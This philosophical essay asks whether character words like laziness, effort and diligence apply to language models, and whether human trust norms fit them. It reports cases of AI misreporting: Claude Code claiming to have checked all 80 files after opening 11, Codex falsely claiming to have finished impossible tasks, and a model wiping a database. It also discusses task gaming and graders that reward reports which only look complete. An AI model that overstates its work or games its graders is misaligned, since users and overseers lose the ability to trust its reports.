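# Effort, motivation and critical thinking in language models, and whether norms of human trust apply to them

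## How language models work, and how words for human character came to be used of them

A language model is a neural network trained first to continue text and then to follow instructions and do tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since late 2023, users have described them in words normally used for human workers, saying that a model is lazy or diligent, or that it tries hard or gives up. People also decide how far to trust a model's work much as they would with a colleague's.

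Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine Fortune about a user who gave 80 files to Claude Code, a programming tool from the company Anthropic. The user told it to go through each file, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude Code reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but the user looked closer and found that it had opened only 11. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports the story second-hand and without the logs, so a reader cannot tell why Claude Code did not open the other 69 files.

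If a junior employee had done this, her manager would complain that she did less than the job required and that she said otherwise. Whether either complaint makes sense against Claude Code depends partly on what sort of thing it is.

### Text, training and grades

A model works on tokens, which are pieces of text that software has converted into whole numbers. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the sequence so far, picks one of the most probable, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. Lydia Hallie, who works on Claude Code, describes these steps in Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026). After the code fragment "const x = await", a well-trained model gives "fetch" a high probability and "banana" almost none. The model computes these probabilities using billions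 of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and nothing a user types afterwards changes them. A user can steer the model by adding documents or instructions to its input, but they affect it only while they remain there.

In the first stage of training, an algorithm runs through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights to make the token that came next more probable. The resulting model can continue text fluently, including text by and about people who work hard, cut corners or make excuses, but it does not yet reliably do what someone asks. To improve this, developers train it further on examples of good answers or on grades. When they use grades, the model produces answers, a grader scores or compares them, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring kind more probable. OpenAI (2024) offers outside developers a simple version that uses pairs of answers, one preferred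 to the other, and recommends it for work such as creative writing, where people differ over which answer is better. Gains in ability come increasingly from this later training, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026 as summarised in Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

The grader may be a person, a program (such as a set of tests that runs the model's code), or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. Developers use LLM judges when there are too many answers for people to read and no program can check them.

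Any of these can reward only what it detects. Suppose an agent does the 80-file job twice, opening every file the first time and only 11 the second, and writes the same confident report both times. A grader that reads only the report gives both runs equal marks. If the grader also favours answers that are quick or use little compute, it marks the second run higher, and training then makes that way of working more probable. This can happen without anyone wanting it or the model planning it. The false report would be easy to check in this job, because a log lists the files that the agent opened. A grader that looked up one random file in the log would expose the false report about 86 per cent of the time, since 69 of the 80 files were never opened. Looking up two files would raise that to 98 per cent. But the log does not show whether the agent read the opened files carefully, so the grader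 would still have to judge that by appearances.

Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, gave Nolan a similar account. He said human reviewers favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough, so models learned to write at length. Long answers are expensive, so developers then pushed for brevity, and where they pushed too far, models began to do less than users had asked. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, likewise attributes work that only appears successful mostly to the grading of hard-to-check tasks. It presents this as an expectation and leaves open how much of the problem would remain if grading were perfect. Both diagnoses are informed, but neither rests on an experiment that varies the grading and measures the effect.

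### Visible reasoning, agents and harnesses

Many current models generate text for their own use before they answer and between the steps of a longer job. This text is called visible reasoning, or chain of thought. The model produces it token by token, like all its other output, and it becomes part of the input for what follows. Users do not always see the original text. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI withheld the raw tokens and displayed a summary produced by a separate mechanism.

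An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a block of text that names a tool and its arguments, such as "Read" and the name of a file. Ordinary software parses the block, fetches the file and appends its contents to the input, and the model continues from there. This is what happens when Claude Code "opens a file". The model writes its closing report in the same loop. If it writes that it read 80 files, nothing in the loop itself ensures that this number matches the "Read" requests it made.

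The software around the model is the harness. It supplies the standing instructions, the tools, the memory of the conversation and the settings, and it can change an agent's conduct while the weights stay exactly as they were. Claude Code gave a clear demonstration in spring 2026. Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 sessions and, as Nolan recounts, concluded that the tool had become "lazy": it quit reasoning early, avoided responsibility and took the easiest action over the best one. Anthropic had by then spent weeks on similar complaints. It traced them, in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, to three changes:

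- On 4 March it lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons, because at the higher one the model sometimes ran so long that the screen seemed frozen.
- On 26 March it meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had stood idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every turn, so the agent carried on with less and less record of why it had done what it had done.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance.

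Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were well founded but that the models were not to blame. The explanation comes from the company whose product was at fault, though it is specific enough to be embarrassing, and Anthropic admits that its own tests at first failed to reproduce the problem. The episode makes it harder to say what "lazy" describes in an agent. A person's laziness goes with her from one job to the next, but much of the "laziness" here came from the product built around the model.

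### From lazy chatbots to agents that report on themselves

People called language models lazy before there were agents. The technology site Digital Trends reproduced a post of 28 November 2023 in which a user wrote that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had become "lazy and incompetent". When asked for a table, it gave three lines. A few days later Matsakis (2023), in *Has ChatGPT really gotten ‘lazy’?*, reported that Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, had asked for roughly 50 lines of code and received a few examples to use as a template for writing the rest himself. Two OpenAI employees attributed at least some of the trouble to a software bug. Matsakis distinguished what the model could do from what it did, since in some cases rewording the request got the whole job done. The ordinary use of "lazy" depends on the same distinction, because we don't call people lazy for failing at what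 they cannot do.

OpenAI replied on 8 December that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that "model behavior can be unpredictable", as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable. It added that it did not think the model had changed itself. With fixed weights it could not have, so the model had not picked up bad habits, whatever users meant by "getting lazier". But OpenAI soon used the word too. In January, its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) promised fewer cases of "laziness", which it explained as the model not completing a task. The maker of a programming tool called aider already had a "lazy coding benchmark", and Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reported that the update had made the problem worse. In February, Nagpaul's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (2024) reported OpenAI's chief executive using the same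 word. Within about ten weeks, the users' complaint had a working definition and a test, neither of which refers to reluctance or anything else inside the model.

"Effort" came into use as the name of a feature. In December 2024 OpenAI gave developers a setting called "reasoning_effort" that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. FutureSearch, a company that builds research agents, found comparable settings at Anthropic and Google, under various names. Anthropic's *Effort*, the documentation for the company's current models, lists five levels from "low" to "max". Hallie advises users who get a wrong result to ask whether Claude did not know enough or did not "try hard enough", and counts a skipped file as a sign of the second. By that rule of thumb, the agent with 80 files did not try hard enough, and the user should have chosen a higher effort level.

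Agents made lapses harder for users to see. In 2023 Wensing could see on his screen that most of the code was missing, but a user whose agent works unattended for an hour may see only its report. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist. The vocabulary used for such lapses grew too. In the same article, a model wipes a developer's database and later "admits" it, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, speaks of models that cheat, lie and scheme. Bengio also describes a sort of "laziness" that is better called task gaming, which means making a task look complete without completing it.

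### Three stances towards a machine

A standard analysis of this kind of talk long predates language models. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) considered someone who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move.

A player who took the *physical stance* would predict the computer's moves from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, except for breakdowns, such as when the computer doesn't move because it isn't plugged in. A player who took the *design stance* would assume that each part does its job and follow the program through. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The player can still take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the machine is rational and has certain information and goals,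 then working out which move would be the most reasonable. This method is precarious because it fails wherever the machine's design is less than optimal, but it gives the player some chance of avoiding defeat.

The user with the 80 files could take any of the three stances. The physical stance could explain a failed disk, but nobody will trace the electrical states of the chips. An engineer who knows that graders rewarded reports that looked finished, or that a bug is deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, can use the design stance to predict gaps in the work. The user, who knows neither of these things, takes the intentional stance and says that the agent wanted to be finished and thought nobody would look.

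Dennett also observed that when an intentional prediction fails, people revise their view of what the other party knew, or of how it weighed its goals, before they doubt that it is rational. Suppose the user expected the agent to open 80 files and it opened 11. Perhaps the agent lacked information because the record of which files it had opened had dropped out of its input. Or perhaps it gave less weight to checking every file than to producing an acceptable report. The first explanation makes the agent forgetful, and only the second makes it anything like lazy. They also lead to different predictions, since a running checklist that the harness keeps in the agent's input should fix the first problem but help much less with the second.

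Dennett's definition never claimed that such systems really have beliefs and desires, so he thought it was misplaced to doubt whether the agent really wants anything. Calling the ascribed states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots" makes no difference to the predictions. Adopting the intentional stance is a practical decision that one can reverse at will.

### Three strengths of attribution

A user who calls an agent lazy may mean only what Dennett's definition requires, or much more. In many disputes about such words, one side means more by them than the other.

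An *as-if attribution* claims only that the word predicts behaviour. In this sense, "Claude Code was lazy with the 80 files" means that it will usually skip items on other long, tedious lists and report them as done. We can test this by giving it more such lists, without looking inside the model.

A *functional attribution* adds that some inner state plays the role the word names. It rests on functionalism, the view that what makes something a given mental state is its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states, whatever it is made of. *Agents and Philosophy*, an online survey of the field, associates this view with Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor. For the 80 files, the claim would be that one state in the computation registered that 69 files remained, that another favoured stopping, and that the two together caused the agent to stop. Altering either state should then change the number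 of files opened. This claim can be false where the as-if claim is true. If the harness had lost the record, "it skips files and says that it did them" might predict the agent's behaviour very well, even though nothing in the model favoured doing less work.

A *full attribution* adds to the functional claim that the state is felt, or that it makes the agent answerable for what it does. In the first case, the agent felt something, such as tedium or reluctance, when it faced the twelfth file. In the second, it deserves blame for the false report, as a moral agent would, whether or not it felt anything. Either can be true without the other. Infants have feelings but aren't held responsible for their actions, and the law holds corporations responsible without assuming that they feel anything. Evidence for the functional claim is not automatically evidence for a full attribution. John Searle,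 whose view the survey also describes, held that a mind needs the causal powers of neurons, so a program with all the right functional relations would still lack a mind.

One question about the 80 files is therefore whether "lazy" fits the agent, and at which of these strengths. The same question arises for "trying", "wanting" and "thinking critically", and the answer may differ from word to word. The other question is about trust norms, the rules between colleagues about when one may take another's word or work without checking and what the other then owes. A manager whose employee tells her that all 80 files are done may ordinarily accept this without checking, and if it turns out to be false, she has a grievance against the employee. It is not obvious that the user of Claude Code may accept the agent's report in the same way, or would have a grievance if it were false.

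An answer to the first question does not settle the second either. An agent might be diligent in the functional sense even though nobody can hold it to its word. People also stop checking a pocket calculator without thinking it diligent, though most philosophers would call that reliance and reserve "trust" for something more. Even if no character word fits the agent, the user still has to decide whether to open the other 69 files.

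## General arguments for and against describing models in psychological terms

Whether a language model can be lazy or diligent depends partly on whether any psychological word applies to it. Philosophers have argued mostly about belief, desire and understanding, and their arguments carry over imperfectly to words for character. Some people attribute models' abilities to human-like capacities, others to shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, so better models are unlikely to end them.

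Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, define *inflationism* as the view that at least some psychological descriptions of language models are accurate or appropriate, and *deflationism* as the view that none are. They start from a presumption in favour of inflationism. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in 1992 that we would infer that a lifelong pen-pal had a mind without ever seeing them, and that it would be arbitrary to deny this just because the pen-pal was a machine. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, similarly notes that if a person gave answers like a chatbot's, we would assume that she wanted to cooperate and believed what she wrote.

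Evidence can overturn this presumption, which also applies less widely than one might hope. We can tell from a person's letters that he has opinions, but we can tell little about whether he is diligent, because to judge that we would have to know how he works when nobody checks.

### Failures that a capable system should not make

One way to defeat the presumption is to find tasks on which a model unexpectedly fails. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the *robustness strategy* and set it out roughly as follows:

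1. If a model has some cognitive capability, it should perform reliably on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. The model fails at some task of that type.
3. So we should become less confident that it has the capability, which is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They give the example of a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor would start to suspect that she was cheating or that he had been reusing questions.

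One reply to the demand for reliable performance is that competent people also fail, so a failure does not by itself show that a model cannot reason. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models still gave that answer when the riddle was changed to make the surgeon a man.

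It is also harder than it looks to show that a model has failed at a task *of the relevant type*. Models were notoriously bad at counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but a model may receive that word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than as single letters, in which case its trouble is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Which tasks are relevant also depends on how finely one defines the capability. A very coarse definition of belief would count a chess computer as having beliefs. A finer one might include the discomfort people tend to feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and a model without that discomfort would then have no beliefs, however well it answered.

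Finally, the conclusion follows only if there is no equally good explanation of the failure that is compatible with the model having the capability. The usual rival explanation is that the model succeeded elsewhere because it had seen the questions in training. Outsiders can rarely prove this because developers mostly keep their training data secret, and it is unclear how different a question must be to count as new.

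These replies work well for capabilities but much less well for diligence, which is a standing disposition to give a task the care it needs. A nurse who can count instruments but often doesn't bother is competent but not diligent. Explaining her failure by saying that she had the ability but didn't use it concedes what a critic of her diligence alleges. Similarly, the agent with the 80 files was clearly able to open a file. One bad run doesn't show that it lacks diligence, but a high rate of such runs would. The same applies to the half of critical thinking that consists of using the skill unprompted.

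### Explanations from training and mechanism

Other deflationists look at causes. What Grzankowski and colleagues call the *etiological strategy* uses facts about how a model came to behave as it does, and in one version it tries to make mental states superfluous:

1. Facts about a model's training or mechanism fully explain some behaviour.
2. This explanation competes with the psychological one, so that anyone who accepts it must reject the other.
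3. It is also the better of the two, usually because it posits fewer things.
4. So the behaviour is no evidence of a mental state.

Grzankowski and colleagues allow that facts about a model's mechanism can explain any output, but only in the trivial way that matter in motion explains everything people do. They doubt that mechanistic and psychological explanations compete. A neuroscientist can describe a person reaching for a glass in terms of nerve cells, and most people would not conclude that the person didn't want a drink. Anyone who thinks that a mechanistic explanation rules out a psychological one in models must either accept the same for humans or explain the difference. The explanation with fewer parts is better only if all else is equal. "It multiplies matrices" is consistent with anything a model does, so it doesn't predict any particular behavior. A psychological hypothesis can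 make predictions that turn out to be wrong. For example, if a model passes a test of whether it can track another person's false belief because it has a general grasp of what others think, it should also pass other tests of the same kind.

They concede that training on text full of people describing their experiences plausibly explains why models produce such descriptions, even if the models have no experiences themselves.

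The complaint about uninformative explanations does not apply to every causal explanation, however. If the agent skipped files because graders had rewarded reports that looked finished, it should skip fewer where graders also checked the log. That explanation is quite good because it can be tested, but the agent could still be lazy. An employee whose manager reads only her reports might become lazy for the same reason, and knowing how she became lazy doesn't show that she isn't. The explanation does weaken the further claim that the agent found the files tedious, because the grading already accounts for all of the behaviour.

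A second version of the strategy tries to exclude mental states altogether:

1. A certain mental state requires a certain kind of history or makeup.
2. Language models lack it.
3. So nothing they do can be evidence of that state.

The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, partly because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues question whether models lack what mental states require. Learning to predict what people write may well involve learning to represent what they think and want, and later training rewards answers according to estimates of what people prefer. They also question the requirements themselves. For instance, some theorists hold that consciousness needs a body, but cognitive scientists still dispute this, and a defender of conscious machines doesn't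 have to accept it.

In a newer argument of this type, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. If they are correct, the report that all 80 files were done had no literal meaning and so was neither true nor false. Others could argue in the opposite direction, from meaningful outputs to intentions, using cases from Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). In these cases, models seem to coin new names for new things, which would be easy to explain if models had beliefs and intentions. Which direction one prefers depends on what one thinks an intention is, so neither argument is likely to persuade the other side.

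### "It only predicts the next token"

The most familiar argument of the superfluity type is that a model cannot really be reasoning, trying or wanting anything, because everything it writes comes from a calculation of probable next tokens.

*Deflating Deflationism* replies that "predicting the next token" covers a very large number of different tasks. Correctly continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", for example, means solving a small exercise in logic. A model might do this by recalling a familiar sentence or by drawing the inference, and the phrase "predicting the next token" doesn't specify which. The phrase also leaves out part of training, since developers later grade whole answers and whole jobs.

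In the two imagined runs of the 80-file job, the agent that opens every file and the agent that opens 11 both predict tokens, so describing them that way leaves out the difference the user cares about. The argument has force only where the training text alone would account for what a model writes. For example, people often write "I worked really hard on this," so a model's writing it is poor evidence that it worked hard.

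### Interpretationism

The arguments so far only answer objections to describing models in psychological terms. The main positive argument for doing so comes from interpretationism, the theory that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. As Lederman and Mahowald present it, the theory doesn't require consciousness, intelligence or any particular inner mechanism. Lederman and Simon Goldstein later applied it to a chatbot in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025).

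Dennett's early account of the intentional stance set aside whether a system really has the states ascribed to it. His later work takes up that question, and Keeling and Street (2026) build on it in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. On this view, a pattern in some data is real if it allows a more efficient description than listing the data bit by bit. Keeling and Street give the example of the "glider", a small shape that travels across the grid in the Game of Life, where cells switch on and off by simple rules. Someone who tracks the glider can predict what happens without calculating every cell. The view holds that beliefs and desires are real in the same sense wherever ascribing them makes accurate prediction manageable.

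This gives them a way to separate chatbots from things onto which people merely project a mind. In the film *Cast Away*, the stranded Chuck befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If his brother joined him and each man separately predicted what Wilson would do from the thoughts he attributed to it, nothing in the ball's behaviour would make their predictions converge. Two users who predict whether an assistant will refuse a request can check, and will correct themselves in the same direction. One could test the word "lazy" in the same way. Users who know nothing about an agent's training would predict which jobs it will skimp on, and if they agreed and were usually right, the word would be justified as an as-if attribution.

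David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted as believing it, and Chalmers leaves open whether this amounts to belief. In passages quoted by Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, he remarks that most philosophers do not think interpretability is enough for belief, and that even very simple systems can have quasi-states. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-desires to cover the flat. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects to interpretationism, the view that such interpretability is enough for belief, because it ascribes mental states to too many machines. Congdon objects that Chalmers's terms leave out what distinguishes a current model from ELIZA, a very simple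 chatbot of the 1960s.

Interpretationism is hard to apply to language models, even for those who accept it. To infer what an animal believes from what it does, we have to know roughly what it wants, as we do with a dog near unattended food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are far less sure which drives a language model has, if any, and that a model which only converses takes no actions we could compare with its words. An agent's report can be compared with a separate log of the files it opened. But one log is not enough to distinguish a forgetful agent from a lazy one, so an interpretationist would need to watch the agent over many jobs, with its record of its own progress sometimes intact and sometimes missing.

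Other philosophers also require certain internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for inner representations together with stable dispositions to act, and find the evidence on dispositions indecisive. Levinstein and Herrmann have also proposed four conditions for belief, which *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* restates: a representation should be accurate, cohere with others, work uniformly across subjects, and be used by the system in what it does. The last condition matters most for a functional reading of "lazy". A representation from which a researcher could decode that 69 files remained would matter little to that reading if the agent's next step never depended on it.

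### Undemanding and demanding states

Grzankowski and colleagues adopt a view they call *modest inflationism*, which holds that we may ascribe a mental state to a model if some plausible account of that state is undemanding and the model satisfies it. For belief, they cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account, in which a belief is an inner state that has a certain content and plays the causal role we expect of beliefs. They urge more caution about states that seem to presuppose a richly integrated mind, such as consciousness, rational deliberation, imaginative creativity and moral agency.

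One objection is that Fodor's account of belief may be wrong. In that case, a model that satisfies it has only "F-belief", belief as Fodor defines it, and pointing this out seems trivial. One reply is that even if the account leaves out much of human belief, it picks out a leaner state that is still genuinely mental. Its proponents present this as a working hypothesis, which is reasonable, but they offer no further argument to someone who denies that F-belief is mental.

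They do not discuss effort or diligence. Of the notions at issue here, motivation is closest to belief and desire. It is whatever starts, directs and sustains behaviour towards a goal, and a state could do all three without being felt. Effort is harder to classify, because a system can devote more or less of a limited capacity to a task without feeling anything, but many people would say that effort must be a burden to whoever makes it. If that burden must be felt, effort requires consciousness.

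Critical thinking can mean a skill or a disposition. The skill of finding the flaw in an argument can be tested like any other. The disposition to weigh reasons for oneself and act on the result comes close to rational deliberation, which is one of the more demanding psychological terms to apply to a model. How demanding the disposition is depends on how much capacity for deliberation it requires.

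Diligence does not obviously require any particular feeling, since a clerk can be diligent whether the work is boring or enjoyable. But it is a standing disposition, so whatever has it must persist from one job to the next. Shirking also requires a duty, because to shirk is to knowingly do less than one owes. Complaining that Claude Code was lazy may therefore imply that it is a moral agent, while complaining that "it didn't want to open the files" does not.

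Describing a model as diligent implies that something lasts long enough to have that trait, and it is not obvious what that something is. Belief does not require this, since an agent might believe that a file is empty for only the length of one conversation.

### Characters and the models that play them

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed describing a chatbot as playing a part, so that we can use ordinary psychological words without ascribing to the model human characteristics that it lacks. They treat apparent deception, one of their two main cases, as the chatbot playing a deceptive character. In a summary on Imperial College London's *Large Language Models* page, Murray Shanahan allows that changes to the systems could gradually make it legitimate to speak of their beliefs literally.

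Applied to traits, the argument is that a trait belongs to whatever keeps it from one situation to the next. A prompt can reverse the traits a model displays without changing its weights, so on this view those traits belong to the character and not to the model. Congdon adds that if an instruction to play a villain immediately inverts a model's quasi-beliefs, they look more like context-dependent predictions than a psychology.

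Keeling and Street argue that, if interpretationism is true, the character a chatbot plays plausibly has beliefs and desires of its own. They contrast it with characters in a game of *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which two friends, Roberta and Callum, play a queen and a bard. We can predict the queen's next remark from her wish for order at court, but also, equally well, from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her idea of the queen. The two players' minds are enough to explain everything the characters say, so the queen has no mind of her own. Keeling and Street find no equivalent of Roberta behind a chatbot's character, because many copies of a model, or several different models, may contribute to one conversation, and because even a fully trained model can produce text outside dialogue that no psychology helps to explain. They take no view on whether the character is conscious.

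The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that no such character persists from one reply to the next. A data centre in Vancouver may compute one reply and another in Virginia the next, and only the written record of the conversation connects them. Keeling and Street respond that identical copies working from the same record carry the character on, just as a series of men in *The Princess Bride* take on the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts. For Chalmers, too, the thing we talk to is tied to a conversation and its memory rather than to any piece of hardware.

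If they are right, the best candidate for having desires is short-lived, which makes it hard to call that candidate diligent, since diligence is a trait shown across many jobs. The default assistant, which developers shape through training and standing instructions, does recur from job to job. "Claude Code is diligent" would then describe that recurring character in a particular harness. Instructions matter even more for some agents. In the systems that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers, the best candidate for a desire is a sentence in the agent's memory of the form "You desire that ...", which anyone with access to the memory could edit.

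In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 40 stories and six models to try to measure how much of a character's conduct comes from the part being played. They stopped each story 50 to 70 per cent of the way through, gave a model detailed personas for the main characters and let it continue the story. At each of 3,846 decisions, they also recorded what the model did with the persona removed, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories. An LLM judge, calibrated against human annotation, placed each action on a five-step scale from yielding to crossing a line by force or deceit.

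They treat the probability of an action as proportional to a product:

(how strongly the persona calls for the action) × (how willing the model is to produce it anyway)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bold persona favours pressing on over holding back by three to one, while the model by itself favours holding back by four to one. Multiplying the odds gives 3 for pressing on and 4 for holding back, so the bold persona holds back about 57 per cent of the time.

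Something similar happened in the stories. On three choices in four, the model stayed within the range the persona allowed even without the persona. The persona demonstrably changed the outcome on fewer than one choice in five, and when the model without the persona departed from what the persona called for, it was usually more cautious. The characters answered questions about their traits and relationships well throughout, so they had not forgotten who they were. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved.

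This counts against the idea that a model has no character of its own and can take on any it is given. But the scale is coarse, and two quite different actions can share a label, so the persona may have had a larger effect than the figure suggests. The study also describes the model without a persona as the trained assistant, so it is not a model stripped of all character. A defender of the role-play view will call the assistant another character that is hard to displace.

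Suppose a prompt saying "you are world-class" improves a model's work. The line contains no knowledge of programming or law, so any skill in the work was already available from the weights. The line probably doesn't create an expert with a mind of its own. Keeling and Street say that the bare instruction "You are a pirate" and the model's tendency to continue text are probably enough to explain the pirate talk, and "world-class" is no richer a description. Alternatively, the line might encourage the existing assistant. One could test this by comparing it with a heading that addresses nobody, such as "Written by a world-class programmer". If the heading worked equally well, encouragement would not be needed to explain the improvement.

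On either reading, the model itself has the skill, but it may not be disposed to use it. A diligent worker takes care without first being told that she is excellent. If the model's work improves only when the prompt includes a line telling it that it is excellent, that is evidence that the model by itself lacks diligence, and at most the model and prompt together have it. A developer who deletes the line may therefore remove the diligence without changing the model's skill.

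## Effort: what it is and whether a model can exert it

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what effort is in people, and the answer determines whether the "effort" setting on a language model is accurately named.

### Accounts of effort in people

In *Towards a Definition of Efforts* (2017), the philosopher Olivier Massin observed that researchers constantly use the concept of effort but rarely define it. On the account he favoured, a person makes an effort when she exerts a force against some resistance to reach a goal. This fits pushing a stalled car better than it fits mental arithmetic, where it is unclear what resists.

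Psychologists have more often defined effort in terms of capacity. Daniel Kahneman, in *Attention and Effort* (1973), treated attention as a limited supply that people distribute among tasks, and effort as the amount a task draws from it. He measured effort partly by pupil size, which increases as a mental task gets harder. In the simplest version of this account, effort is the use of a limited capacity to pursue a goal, whether or not it feels like anything.

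The rival view is that effort must be felt as a burden. On this view, a chess player who calculates for three hours, fully absorbed and feeling no strain, has made little effort, even though she has used a great deal of her capacity.

In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013), Robert Kurzban and colleagues tried to explain the purpose of the feeling of effort. Some mental processes, such as working memory, can serve only a few purposes at once, so using them for one task limits their use for others. They proposed that a task feels effortful when these processes could be doing something more valuable. That would explain why proofreading the same text feels harder with a phone on the desk.

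### Difficulty, time, output and merit

Effort is distinct from difficulty, time spent, output and merit, though it often accompanies them. Difficulty depends on how a task compares with the ability of whoever does it, so a suitcase can be hard for a child to lift and easy for a porter. A night watchman can work eight hours with hardly any effort. Output depends on ability as well as effort. Merit depends on what the effort was for, since a burglar may work very hard.

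Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, used an imaginary game show that separates some of these with simple arithmetic. Two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength, which is the greatest force she could exert, and an effort, which is the share of it that she does exert:

force = strength × effort

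Anna and Ben can lift a box together if their forces add up to at least its weight. Suppose the box weighs 5 and each of them has strength 5. Anna makes an effort of 20 per cent and Ben one of 60 per cent, so their forces are 1 and 3, and they fail. With Ben's effort fixed, they would have lifted the box if Anna had made an effort of at least 40 per cent, which is true of about three quarters of the effort levels above her actual one. With Anna's effort fixed, Ben would have needed at least 80 per cent, which is true of only about half of the levels above his.

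When people assign blame, they consider how little someone tried and how easily the result could have been different if the contestants had tried harder. A formula that averages the two correlated with people's judgements at 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. When two contestants exerted the same force, people gave more credit to the weaker one and more blame to the stronger one. Xiang and colleagues put the same 55 scenarios to three older models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4. These models judged contestants mostly by the force they produced, whereas people judged them by effort. This is not evidence about whether a model itself makes an effort.

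People have a practical reason to track effort. A contestant can decide to try harder next time but can't decide to be stronger, so praising or blaming her effort may change what she does. This reason only partly applies to a language model, because criticism affects the model only while it remains in the input. It is still useful to know whether a model failed for lack of effort or lack of ability, because a user can fix a lack of effort by changing a setting but may need a different model if the ability is missing.

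### "Work costs nothing to an LLM"

In *The peril of laziness lost*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) complained that language models are not lazy enough. He was alluding to Larry Wall, the creator of the programming language Perl, who jokingly listed laziness among a programmer's virtues. A programmer who hates repetitive work will think hard to find a simple design that saves her time later. "Work costs nothing to an LLM," Cantrill wrote, so a model has no such reason to keep things simple and will keep adding code. His example was Garry Tan, who boasted of producing 37,000 lines of code a day with models. Another engineer examined what Tan had built and found a stray text editor and eight versions of the same logo, one of them an empty file.

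Cantrill was writing about software design, but his remark suggests a more general argument:

1. To exert effort, a thing must bear some cost of its own for exerting itself.
2. The costs of a model's computation fall on the company that runs it and the people who use it.
3. So a model exerts no effort, however much it computes.

The second premise is plainly true of money. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director who audited Claude Code, calculated that her March usage would have cost $42,121 at Anthropic's pay-as-you-go rates. Her subscription cost $400. The difference gave Anthropic a reason to economise, but the model paid nothing.

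Besides costing money, reasoning takes up space in the model's context window, the limited number of tokens it can take in at once. OpenAI tells developers that one problem may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and advises them to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output when they start. If the model reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, the user pays and receives no visible answer. So tokens used on one part of a job can leave too few for the rest, which is an opportunity cost in the ordinary sense. It is less clear whether this is a cost *to the model* in Kurzban's sense, because a model could run out of tokens without having weighed one use of them against another.

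Training can also penalize long answers. Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot described one way to do this in their technical report on the model Kimi k1.5 (2025). The model answers the same problem several times. A correct answer gains up to half a point for being shorter than the others and loses up to half a point for being longer. A wrong answer gets nothing for being short. A simpler penalty might subtract 0.01 from the grade for every 1,000 tokens, where a correct answer is worth 1. Under that rule, another 10,000 tokens raise the expected grade only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. A model trained in this way will tend to stop at about the point where more tokens would lower its expected grade.

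A reluctance can outlast the conditions that produced it. People's reluctance to exert themselves presumably evolved when food was scarce, and they still have it when food is plentiful. Someone who accepts the general argument could therefore make only a weak objection by pointing out that length penalties apply only during training. A better objection is that lowering a model's score needn't cause any unpleasant feeling. If effort has to be felt, length penalties are no evidence that models make any.

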